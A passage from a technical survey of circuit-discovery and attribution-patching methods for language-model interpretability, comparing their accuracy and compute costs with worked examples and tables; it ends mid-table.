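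The filter can discard essential components. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads stop the model from repeating the wrong name. They work together, so each receives a low score individually, and EAP drops some of them when producing a very sparse circuit. Gu and colleagues avoid this by setting a very low cut-off at the filtering stage. They tested one task on one small model and didn't tune the cut-off, so it is unclear how low it would need to be for other tasks or models. They also don't explain why the second stage takes half the time, even though they used Edge Pruning's published settings.

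### The claim of a circuit from a 70-billion-parameter model

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) makes the largest claim. It reports extracting a circuit from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 28,400 seconds (7.9 hours). There are good reasons to doubt this result, but if it held up, it would make circuit search feasible on much larger models than Edge Pruning has handled.

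The method first trains transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate each MLP's computation with a small number of active features. It links the features into a graph, using gradients to estimate their influence on one another, and clusters them into groups. A graph neural network, trained on circuits from smaller models or on expert labels, predicts which groups belong to the circuit. Finally, the method removes the chosen features one by one to check that they matter. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the task was addition modulo 113, and the circuit had 347 features and 8,923 edges.

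Two tables give conflicting times for the 70-billion-parameter model, 28,400 seconds in one and 28.4 hours in the other, which is 3.6 times as long. The tables agree for the smallest models, so this may be a unit error, but the discussion also gives the time as "under 30 hours". Uddin and colleagues don't name the hardware or say whether the time includes training the transcoders.

The reported memory use of 320 gigabytes is also hard to reconcile with the design. The method predicts each layer's features from those of the layer before, using a matrix with one entry for every pair of features. With 65,536 features per layer, each matrix has 4.3 billion entries. The 79 matrices for an 80-layer model would together have about 340 billion, nearly five times the model's parameter count, and would fill about 680 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Handling one pair of layers at a time would require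 less memory, but the paper describes a single training objective for all layers.

The paper lists as a baseline an "exhaustive" search of GPT-2 small that took 14,400 seconds and found a circuit of 47 features. The search can't have been exhaustive, because checking just the subsets of those 47 features would take 1.4 × 10^14 evaluations, or about 10 billion per second.

The main quality measure is also hard to interpret. The paper reports that the circuit preserved 82% of the model's behaviour, meaning the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's, but it doesn't give the full model's accuracy. If the full model rarely gets these sums right, preserving 82% of its accuracy means little. The paper acknowledges that the method leaves out attention heads, which a model needs to combine two numbers from different positions. The theorem behind the speed claim bounds the time for a guided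 search through the groups, but it doesn't show that this search finds the smallest circuit, so the comparison with exhaustive enumeration is between two different problems.

The paper also shows signs of carelessness. It says that existing methods fail beyond two billion parameters, yet its reference list includes the Edge Pruning paper, which reached 13 billion. It credits both that paper and the HAP paper to the wrong people. The code is available only on request, which makes the result hard for others to check. For now, the 70-billion figure is best treated as unverified and not used to plan a budget. The CodeLlama-13B run is a much safer reference point because it has public code and a detailed account of its hardware.

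### Running times compared

The times below come from runs with different prompts, software and settings, which can affect running time as much as the algorithm does. EAP took 21 seconds on 200 indirect-object examples in Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison and 4 seconds in Gu and colleagues', both on one H100. ACDC's times on GPT-2 small range from 8 minutes with 50 prompts to 11.3 hours with 400. The ACDC pass counts are upper limits, calculated as if the search tested every edge.

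| Method and source | Model | Passes or steps | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, heads not split (Conmy and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | up to 0.6 million passes (50 prompts) | 8 minutes | 1 A100 |
| ACDC (Bhaskar and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | up to 6.6 million passes (200 prompts) | 5.2 hours | 1 H100 |
| ACDC (Wang, Yang and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | up to 32,923 passes per prompt | 99 minutes | not given with the timings |
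| PAHQ (Wang, Yang and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | up to 32,923 passes per prompt | 21 minutes | not given with the timings |
| Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | 3,000 steps, equal to about 0.5 million passes | 46 minutes | 1 H100 |
| HAP (Gu and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | EAP, then Edge Pruning at its published settings | 26 minutes | 1 H100 |
| Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues) | CodeLlama-13B | 6,000 steps | 35 hours | 32 H100s |
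| Hierarchical extraction, unverified (Uddin and colleagues) | Llama 70B | not given | 7.9 or 28.4 hours | not named; 320 GB of memory |

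## Attribution patching: estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of changing an activation, assuming that the metric responds linearly to the change. Automated circuit search instead reruns the model for every edge it tests or trains a mask over thousands of steps. *Attribution Patching* describes how Nanda developed the method at Anthropic, an AI company, in early 2022. Activation patching was practical on small models and for coarse components, but needing one forward pass per measurement made it impractical for single neurons, pairs of heads or large models. Nanda wanted a fast way to generate hypotheses, which researchers would then check with more rigorous methods.

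### The Taylor expansion

Fix the clean prompt and let f(a) be the value of the metric when component n has the activation a and every later layer responds. Exact patching runs the model to find f at the corrupted activation and subtracts f at the clean one. A Taylor expansion writes the same function in terms of its behaviour at the clean activation:

f(a) = f(clean) + (a − clean) · gradient of f at clean + higher-order terms

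Dropping the higher-order terms and setting a to the corrupted activation gives the estimate:

I(n) ≈ ( n(corrupted) − n(clean) ) · ∂L/∂n

where L is the metric and the gradient comes from the clean run. An activation is usually a vector, so the dot means multiplying the change in each number by its slope and adding up the products. The error is whatever the higher-order terms would have contributed. It grows with the size of the change and with how sharply f curves.

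One gradient computation is enough for all components because every patch starts from the same unpatched clean run, and a single backward pass gives the slope at every activation. Training uses these slopes to compute the gradients for the weights, while attribution patching uses them directly. The expansion predates its use on language models, and Kramár and colleagues trace it to papers from 2016 and 2017 on making image networks smaller and faster.

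### One run for every component

For one prompt pair, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the activations and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric to get the gradient at every stored activation.
4. For each component, subtract the clean activation from the corrupted one and take the dot product with the gradient.

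If a forward pass takes compute C, the first two steps take 2C and the backward pass takes about 2C more, for a total of about 4C. The total is closer to 3C if the software skips the gradients for the weights. Step 4 adds almost nothing. In GPT-2 small, each head's output has 64 numbers before the model projects it into the residual stream, so scoring all 144 heads takes 9,216 multiplications per token, compared with about 85 million for a forward pass.

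Denoising works the same way with the two prompts exchanged, and Nanda's original version runs the backward pass on the corrupted prompt. Estimating both directions takes a second backward pass, for a total of about 6C. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024), a framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders, runs both backward passes on models up to Gemma-2-2B and averages the gradients.

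The estimates also add up within a layer. A head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. A researcher can therefore look at a layer, then its heads, then each head at each token, without running the model again. Adding scores across layers would count some of the effect twice, because an early head's gradient already includes its influence through later heads.

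Attribution patching takes 4C of compute for each prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates across pairs, so that a component with a positive effect on one pair and a negative effect on another doesn't appear unimportant.

### A small example worked by hand

Suppose that a model's metric depends on two components in this way:

L = 3a₁ + a₂² + 4σ(b)

Component A is a head with two outputs, a₁ and a₂. Component B produces an attention score b, which the sigmoid function σ converts into a weight between 0 and 1. Real attention uses softmax instead, but Kramár and colleagues point out that softmax reduces to a sigmoid when only one key changes.

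| | Clean | Corrupted | Change | Gradient at clean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −1.50 |
| a₂ | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 2 × 2.0 = 4 | −0.80 |
| b | 5 | −1 | −6 | 4 × 0.00665 = 0.0266 | −0.16 |

The estimate for A is −1.50 − 0.80 = −2.30. With the corrupted values in the formula, A's part of the metric falls from 3 + 4 = 7 to 1.5 + 3.24 = 4.74, so the exact effect is −2.26. The estimate is within 2% of this because a₁ enters the metric linearly and a₂, which enters nonlinearly, changes only slightly.

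The estimate for B is −0.16. The exact effect is 4 × (σ(−1) − σ(5)) = 4 × (0.269 − 0.993) = −2.90, about 18 times as large. The sigmoid is almost flat at b = 5, so the gradient there doesn't reflect the steep drop near b = 0. B has the larger true effect, but a ranking by estimates would put it far below A.

Starting from the corrupted prompt overestimates the effect instead. The sigmoid is steep at b = −1, where the gradient is 4 × 0.197 = 0.786. Multiplying by a change of +6 gives 4.72, compared with an exact effect of 2.90. An overestimate like this wastes some checking time, but an underestimate can hide a component altogether. Flat regions, where the gradient is too small, are a common cause of such false negatives in real models.

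### Estimating every edge

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component u to component v,

I(u → v) ≈ ( u(corrupted) − u(clean) ) · ∂L/∂(input to v)

The first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver. All edges into v share one gradient because the input to v is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, and changing one term changes the sum by the same amount. That gradient must cover only the influence that passes through v. Nanda suggests imagining a copy of the residual stream that only v reads, and taking the gradient with respect to that copy.

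The run again takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The program then puts the senders' changes in the rows of one matrix and the receivers' gradients in the rows of another, and a single matrix multiplication gives the scores for all sender-receiver pairs. EAP averages each edge's score over the prompt pairs, sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k as its estimate of the circuit.

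Nanda expected the straight-line assumption to be more plausible for edges than for whole components, because patching one edge changes little. The assumption can still fail badly. When Syed and colleagues tested a small model on completing Python documentation, the estimated effects correlated only weakly with the exact ones (R² = 0.27). They didn't run the full set of exact edge patches on GPT-2 small because it took too much compute.

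The number of dot products is no longer negligible. Each edge takes one multiplication per unit of width at every token, so the total is

multiplications = edges × width × tokens

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and a width of 768, so the products for all its edges take 25 million multiplications per token, or about 0.3 of a forward pass. They take 0.8 of a pass for Llama 3 8B and 4.6 passes for Chinchilla. Estimating all of Chinchilla's edges therefore takes more compute for the products than for the passes. If models grow in the proportions assumed earlier, the compute for the products grows as the 5/3 power of the parameter count, the same rate as for exact patching of every head or neuron.

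The products become a serious obstacle when each neuron is a separate component. GPT-2 small has about 623 million connections between neurons in different layers, and computing a 768-number dot product for each would take as much compute as 5,600 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues note that the strength of a connection depends mostly on fixed weights, so a program can multiply the weight matrices together once and then use a single multiplication per connection and token. But the resulting matrices are 11 times the size of GPT-2 small's MLP weights and 79 times the size of Chinchilla's. At two bytes per number, Chinchilla's would fill nearly 7 terabytes. Kramár and colleagues suggest looking for ways to compute only the largest estimates instead of storing them all.

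### Memory for the backward pass

Attribution patching has to keep activations that exact patching can discard, both for the backward pass and for the subtraction in step 4.

A rough count for Chinchilla's neurons on a 1,024-token prompt shows how much this takes. In each layer, the backward pass needs the inputs to two normalisation steps, the queries, keys and values, and each neuron's value before its activation function. For each token that is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 numbers per unit of width:

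- Stored values for the backward pass: 9 × 8,192 × 80 × 1,024 ≈ 6.0 billion numbers, or 12 gigabytes at two bytes each.
- Attention weights, one for every head and pair of tokens: 64 × 80 × 1,024² ≈ 5.4 billion numbers, or 11 gigabytes.
- Neuron activations from both prompts: 2 × 2.7 billion numbers, or 11 gigabytes.

The total is about 34 gigabytes, on top of 140 for the model's weights. Storing a gradient for every weight would take another 140 gigabytes, so it is important to switch this off. The program can avoid storing all the gradients at the neurons by computing each layer's scores as the backward pass reaches it. It can also recompute activations instead of storing them, which raises the total compute from about 4C to 5C.

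The edge version can need more memory. Storing every sender's change at the full width of the residual stream would take 87 gigabytes for Chinchilla on the same prompt. A head's output has only 128 numbers before the model projects it to a width of 8,192, so the program can avoid most of this storage by keeping the short version and projecting it when needed.

### Compute compared with exact patching

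An exhaustive sweep of S components at T positions takes S × T + 2 forward passes per prompt pair. Dividing by 4 gives the speed-up:

speed-up ≈ (S × T + 2) / 4

The table applies this to models and prompts from earlier sections, and adds GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. For edges, the attribution patching compute includes the dot products.

| Components | Exact patching, forward passes | Attribution patching, equivalent forward passes | Speed-up |
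|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 14 tokens: layers | 14 | 4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 small, 14 tokens: heads | 146 | 4 | 37 |
| GPT-2 small, 14 tokens: heads at each position | 2,018 | 4 | 505 |
| GPT-2 small, 14 tokens: edges | 32,493 | 4.3 | 7,600 |
| GPT-2 small, 14 tokens: neurons at each position | 516,098 | 4 | 129,000 |
| GPT-2 XL, 100 tokens: heads at each position | 120,002 | 4 | 30,000 |
| Chinchilla, 1,024 tokens: edges | 39.7 million | 8.6 | 4.6 million |
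| Chinchilla, 1,024 tokens: neurons at each position | 2.7 billion | 4 | 671 million |

The processor that would need 12 years to patch every neuron in Chinchilla would take 0.6 seconds to estimate their effects with attribution patching. For a model with ten times the parameters, estimating every neuron's effect takes 10 times the compute, while measuring every effect exactly takes 46 times.

These ratios hold only if exact patching uses no shortcuts. Nanda calls his figure of 30,000 somewhat unfair because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions at once, then split only the important heads by position. Restarting from stored activations also reduced the 2,016 head patches on the indirect-object sentence to the equivalent of 84 passes, which would cut the speed-up from 505 to about 20. Shortcuts matter much less when there are millions of components.

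### What the method still needs

Both kinds of patching require access to the model's internal activations, so neither works through a service that returns only text. Attribution patching also requires a backward pass, so the weights must be in a form that software can differentiate through. Programs built only for generating text may not support this.

The metric must be differentiable and have a nonzero gradient at the starting point. Accuracy doesn't work because it stays constant until the model's answer changes. The KL divergence from the clean output, which Conmy and colleagues recommended for ACDC, doesn't work either. It is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and so is every estimate. Syed and colleagues used the logit difference and similar task metrics instead. Nanda also proposes using an activation inside the model as the metric, such as the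 value of one neuron. This leaves fewer layers between the component and the metric, so the straight-line assumption is less likely to fail.

The prompts still need to form a matched pair with aligned tokens, because step 4 subtracts one activation from the other position by position. The gradient must come from a sensible run of the model, but the replacement values can be anything, including zeros or averages. Nanda uses this in a variant that needs no corrupted prompt, multiplying each attention weight by its gradient to estimate the effect of setting that weight to zero. One forward and one backward pass give these estimates for every head and every pair of tokens in any text.

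### Coarse components

Nanda compared estimates with exact patches on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for the heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of most layers, but poorly for the residual stream as a whole and for the first MLP.

Nanda blames much of the residual stream problem on layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a fixed length before it enters each block. Making the stream longer or shorter doesn't change what the block receives, so the gradient along the stream's own direction is zero. A single head's output is a small part of the stream and mostly points in another direction, so this hardly affects its estimate. Replacing the whole stream is a large change, and the estimate ignores any part of it that lies along the old direction. Nanda had expected estimates near the last layer to be almost perfect,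 because little computation remains after it, and was surprised when they weren't. The first MLP seems to work as an extension of the token embeddings. Tokens are discrete, so a straight line from one token's value to another's passes through points that may not represent anything in the model.

Exact patching can usually make up for this weakness, because there are few coarse components. Measuring all 12 layers of GPT-2 small takes 14 passes with exact patching, instead of 4 with attribution patching. Long prompts are an exception, because patching each of Chinchilla's 80 layers at each of 1,024 positions would take 81,920 passes per prompt pair. For such cases, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching components in groups.

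## Where the linear estimate fails and what each repair costs

Attribution patching is usually accurate for heads and neurons, but it sometimes gives a low score to one with a large effect. Kramár and colleagues looked for such false negatives in Pythia, an open family of research models, at sizes up to 12 billion parameters, and traced many to saturated attention or to positive and negative effects that cancel. Errors also arise because all the layers after a component can respond nonlinearly to a patch. Some repairs take no extra compute, while others take more than exact patching. C is again the compute for one forward pass, and a backward pass takes about 2C.

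### Saturated attention

An attention head multiplies queries by keys to get scores, and softmax turns the scores for each query into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is close to 1, the gradient is nearly zero, as it was for component B in the earlier worked example (exact effect −2.90, estimate −0.16).

Kramár and colleagues repair this by recomputing the softmax and using the gradient only for what comes after it:

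I(n) ≈ (attention weights with n patched − clean attention weights) · ∂L/∂(attention weights)

For component B, the weight falls from 0.993 to 0.269 and the gradient with respect to the weight is 4, so the estimate is −2.90. The match is exact because the metric in that example is linear in the weight. In a real model, the estimate still treats the later layers as linear.

To correct the estimate for queries, the program combines the corrupted queries with the clean keys and recomputes the attention weights. Keys are harder, because many later tokens attend to the same key. With T tokens, patching each key in turn and recomputing T weights for each of T queries takes about T³ operations per head. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T² by using a property of softmax. If a patch raises one weight from 0.5 to 0.6, the other weights all shrink by the same factor, 0.4/0.5. The program therefore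 needs only one new number for each pair of query and key.

Together, the two corrections take less than two forward passes. On short prompts they take much less, because the program reuses stored queries and keys and skips the MLPs. For Chinchilla on 1,024 tokens, they should take a few per cent of a forward pass, since attention scores and weighted sums add only about 2% to a pass. On a factual-recall prompt in Pythia-12B, the two corrections accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components.

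The fix changes only query and key scores, so the score of a head whose output feeds a saturated head in a later layer still depends on the flat gradient there.

Neurons also have flat regions, but these are easier to avoid. An exact patch has the same effect whether it replaces a neuron's value before or after the activation function. Attribution patching is more accurate after it, because there is one less nonlinear step to approximate, and patching there adds no compute. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a median relative error of 35.2% before the activation function and 4.3% after it in Pythia-410M.

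### Cancelling effects

A component affects the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Suppose a component adds 5.0 to the metric directly and a later layer removes 4.5 as a result, so the true effect is 0.5. If the gradient-based estimate of that removal is 10% too large, the estimated total is 5.0 − 4.95 = 0.05, which is ten times too small.

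Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which removes the paths that run through that layer. It then combines the results:

estimate = 1/(L − 1) × Σ over layers ℓ of | estimate with layer ℓ dropped |

In a 12-layer version of the invented example, dropping the layer that counteracts the component gives 5.0. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other ten gives 0.05. These sum to 5.5, and dividing by 11 gives 0.5. The exact match is a coincidence, but the component no longer falls out of the ranking.

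Some evidence suggests that cancellation causes false negatives in practice. Kramár and colleagues compared direct and total effects for the three neurons that GradDrop helped most on the factual-recall prompt. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

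L backward passes take about 2L × C. Dropping a layer doesn't change the gradients in later layers, so the program can reuse those and recompute only the earlier ones. On average this leaves about half of each pass, or (L + 1)/2 full passes in total. For GPT-2 small, reuse reduces the extra compute from 24C to 13C. For Chinchilla, it reduces it from 160C to 81C, which is still small next to the compute for billions of exact neuron patches but about 20 times that of the plain estimate.

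Cancellation often depends on the prompt pair, so averaging over many pairs reduces the benefit of GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues recommend using both GradDrop and the query-key fix for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the query-key fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They also leave GradDrop out of their method for edges, because it would multiply the number of dot products and because separate scores for a component's outgoing edges can already show which paths cancel. AtP*, which combines both fixes, worked noticeably worse on the indirect-object task when clean values were copied into the corrupted run, and they have no satisfactory explanation for this.

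### Curvature in the rest of the network

The query-key fix handles one nonlinear step exactly, but a patch also passes through every later layer. Zhang and Wang extend the Taylor expansion by one term to estimate the error from all of them:

exact effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each slope changes as each activation changes. The product δᵀHδ measures the curvature in the direction of the patch. The remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ is an upper bound on how quickly the curvature changes along the way. Halving δ therefore cuts the curvature term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth.

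In the earlier example, the metric depends on the square of a₂, the output of component A. The second-order term is ½ × 2 × (−0.2)² = 0.04, which raises the estimate for A from −2.30 to the exact value of −2.26. For component B, the corrected estimate is −0.63, still far from the exact value of −2.90. The correction for B is small because the sigmoid has little curvature at the clean point, where it is almost flat, and bends further along.

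Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of a component's own activation function is a poor guide to the curvature of the full network. Across three model families, the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors of more than 750%.

Storing the full Hessian would take too much memory for large components, but the correction needs only its product with δ:

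1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient, and keep a record of how the program computed it.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with δ, which gives a single number.
3. Run another backward pass from that number to get Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it and add it to the original estimate.

For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K smaller steps and apply the correction at the start of each. The upper bound on the remainder then falls as 1/K². Using five steps gives −2.98 for component B, within 3% of the exact effect, but requires five forward and ten backward passes instead of one forward and two backward.

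### Integrated gradients: moving one component or all of them

Integrated gradients deals with curvature without second derivatives. It averages the gradient at S points on the straight line between the clean and corrupted activations and multiplies the average by the change:

estimate = δ · (1/S) × Σ of the gradients at the S points

With five evenly spaced points, the estimate for component B is −2.92. If only one component moves along the line, the estimate approaches the exact patching effect as the number of points, S, grows, because integrating a function's slope gives its total change.

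Doing this separately for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, with ten points per head, takes 10,240 forward passes and as many backward passes for each prompt, or about 30,700C. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days for one task at this model size. Exact patching of the same heads takes 1,026C, so this version takes 30 times as much compute as the measurement it approximates, though it can still serve as a research baseline.

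The version called EAP-IG moves all components together. At each point, it sets every component to a mix of its clean and corrupted values, using the same proportions for all, then runs one forward and one backward pass to score the whole graph. Ten points take about 30C per prompt, plus the corrupted run and the dot products for the edges. The number of passes no longer depends on the number of components.

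EAP-IG and exact patching of a single component measure different quantities. Suppose the metric is a × b, with both components equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching a alone lowers the metric from 1 to 0, an effect of −1, and plain attribution patching gives exactly this value. EAP-IG lowers b at the same time, so the average gradient for a is only ½ and its score is −0.5. b also scores −0.5, so EAP-IG has divided the effect of patching both, −1, between them. This may be more useful for building a circuit than the effect of patching each component alone.

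### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Other methods keep the two forward passes and one backward pass but replace some of the derivatives. Relevance patching, introduced by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, borrows its rules from an older technique for explaining neural networks, layer-wise relevance propagation. That technique passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Relevance patching multiplies the resulting coefficient, instead of the ordinary gradient, by the change in the activation. It changes the backward pass in these ways:

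- In layer normalisation, it treats the scaling factor as constant.
- In an activation function such as GELU, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the local slope.
- In attention, it treats the weights as constant, so the score passes only through the values that a head copies.
- Where two signals multiply each other, it halves the result to avoid counting a shared input twice.

Linear layers can keep their normal gradients or use variants that reduce noise. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patches on 100 indirect-object prompt pairs in eight models, the largest being Qwen2-7B. The estimates improved most for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had found plain attribution patching unreliable. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The improvement required no extra passes, but estimates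 can correlate highly with exact effects and still be the wrong size.

Relevance patching treats attention weights as constant, so it misses any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends. A component that acts only in this way, such as Component B, which produces an attention score, would be assigned zero relevance.

Freezing the normalisation factor doesn't always help. Kramár and colleagues analysed a toy model that only rescales a vector to length 1. If the patch rotates a clean vector of length 1 by 90 degrees, the frozen version is exact and the ordinary gradient is badly wrong. If the patch only lengthens the vector by 10%, the gradient correctly predicts no change in the output, while the frozen version predicts a 10% increase. Freezing should therefore improve the estimate for large patches to the residual stream but will often make it worse for small ones, such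 as patches to a single head.

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) introduce GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), which keeps the path through the attention weights but changes its gradient. It addresses a problem they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5 to two tokens with identical values and almost nothing to a third. Lowering one token's score moves its weight to the other, so the output barely changes. The gradient for each score is therefore close to zero, even though lowering both would change the output.

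GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which spreads the attention weights more evenly. The third token then gets a noticeable share and, because its value differs, the gradient no longer disappears. This is meant to approximate the effect of changing several scores together. Exact patching of one score would correctly show almost no effect, so GIM estimates a different quantity from the query-key fix.

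GIM also freezes layer normalisation and halves gradients where two signals multiply. Edin and colleagues give an example in which the same input X produces a query of 4X and a key of 5X. At X = 3 their product is 180. Reducing X to zero therefore lowers the product by 180, but the linear estimate of the drop is 360, so halving it gives the right answer. Halving works less well for smaller changes. If X falls only to 2.7, the product falls by 34.2, while the ordinary estimate is 36 and the halved one is 18.

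These differences may explain why GIM does well in some tests and poorly in others. Edin and colleagues report leading scores on a circuit benchmark, but Zhang and Wang found that GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching for individual heads on 12 of 13 tasks. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, GIM increased the error on the most important heads from 18% to 55%. Zhang and Wang also mention another alternative, EAP-GP, a variant of edge attribution patching intended to reduce saturation.

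### How much the Hessian correction improves accuracy

Zhang and Wang tested their correction on 14 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were indirect-object sentences, completing a date range with a later year, and factual recall. They swapped names in the first task and replaced one token with a random one in the other two. They measured the log-probability of the right answer.

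Their main measure is the mean absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of the exact effects. For plain attribution patching, this error ranged from 7% to 69%. The table shows eight of the combinations.

| Model and task | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
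| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, later year | 7.4% | 0.6% | not run | not run |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
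| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

One step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations but more than doubled it in the other, the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to patches so large that the curvature at the starting point no longer describes what happens further along. Five steps brought the error below that of the plain estimate.

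The correction did much less for factual recall. Across the five models tested, one step reduced the error by 4% to 17%, and five steps left errors of 32% to 64%. The paper's headline reductions of 72% to 90% for attention heads match a different measure, the median over all heads and prompts, which includes the many heads with small effects. Random replacement tokens may be part of the reason the correction did less. With natural swaps, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, one step roughly halved the average error over all heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M, but Zhang and Wang don't give the error for the top five heads in that test.

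On the Pythia-410M indirect-object task, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35, even though moving one head at a time should bring the error towards zero as points are added. The five-step correction also stalled near 18%, although the upper bound on its remainder should have fallen 25-fold. The metric may change too sharply for a few dozen points to capture, or the estimates and the exact patches may measure slightly different changes. Zhang and Wang treat integrated gradients as the upper limit on accuracy and don't explain why its error levels off so far from zero.

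Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has an exact effect of 0.765 on the indirect-object task and ranks 7th among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 would miss it. One step of the correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The researcher would then keep the head, but the estimate is still only about half the true effect.

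Some components need no correction. For sparse autoencoder features at two layers of GPT-2 small, the plain estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with exact patching.

### When correcting takes more compute than measuring

Zhang and Wang give two counts of the backward passes their method needs. In the main text, they count passes per head: one for attribution patching, two for the one-step correction and ten for five steps. In the appendix, they say two passes per prompt are enough for all components together. Whether the method saves compute depends on which count applies.

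If each head needs its own two backward passes, the correction takes about 4C per head. An exact patch takes C and has no approximation error. For head 11 in layer 4, a single patched run gives the exact value, 0.765. All heads can share the first backward pass because it starts from the same clean run, but each still needs a second, at about 2C. Skipping the weight gradients might reduce this to about C, which is no better than the exact patch. Correcting components one at a time is therefore not worthwhile.

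Correcting all components together takes only about 2C more than plain attribution patching, the same as two exact patches. That would be an excellent bargain, but the calculation also picks up interactions between components. For component i, the combined product gives

δᵢᵀ(Hδ)ᵢ = δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ over j ≠ i of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

Only the first term belongs to an isolated patch. In the a × b example, that term is zero, so the original estimate of −1 is already exact. Adding the interaction term of 0.5 changes the estimate to −0.5, which matches EAP-IG. Zhang and Wang discuss interaction terms for joint patches but don't say how their combined calculation removes them. One way would be to randomly flip the signs of the components' changes and average over several runs, so that the interactions tend to cancel. Each run would add at least one more backward pass.

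The reported timings don't show which version was used. One-step correction took 1.1 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.4 for the plain estimate, and 8.9 seconds on Pythia-2.8B, compared with 3.1. Both ratios suggest a combined calculation. On the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, however, the one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task. No task had more than 200 prompts, so the longest run averaged more than eight GPU-minutes per prompt. That is long for two backward passes and looks more like a calculation repeated for each head. In a separate timing test on GPT-2 small, one step took 5.8 seconds and five steps took only 4.5, which is hard to explain with either version.

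Exact patching would also have been competitive in running time. If running time is proportional to the number of passes, patching all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 20 GPU-hours, a thirtieth of the 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients and within the range for the one-step correction. Zhang and Wang needed exact patches of the heads to calculate their error rates, so they had already run them on the models where they call integrated gradients infeasible.

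They suggest saving compute by correcting only doubtful estimates. Their reliability score compares the curvature term with the estimate itself:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |plain estimate|

When R is near 1, the correction is about as large as the estimate. R is 1.32 for head 11 in layer 4. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the components with R of at least 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute.

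That figure appears to leave out the compute needed to find those components. Calculating R requires δᵀHδ for every component, and the one-step correction is then a single addition, so skipping it saves almost nothing. A selective approach makes more sense if the flagged components then get a repair that takes more compute, such as a five-step correction or an exact patch. An exact patch is better because it takes less compute than five steps and leaves no error.

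The score is also a fairly imprecise filter. In a test on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. It flagged 40% of all components, too many to patch exactly in a large model. Guided-AP instead uses a few exact patches to learn the errors of attribution patching.

### The repairs compared

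For one prompt pair, plain attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The table below shows the compute each repair adds to that. The last column gives the largest model in the tests described above.

| Method | Extra passes | Error it addresses | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
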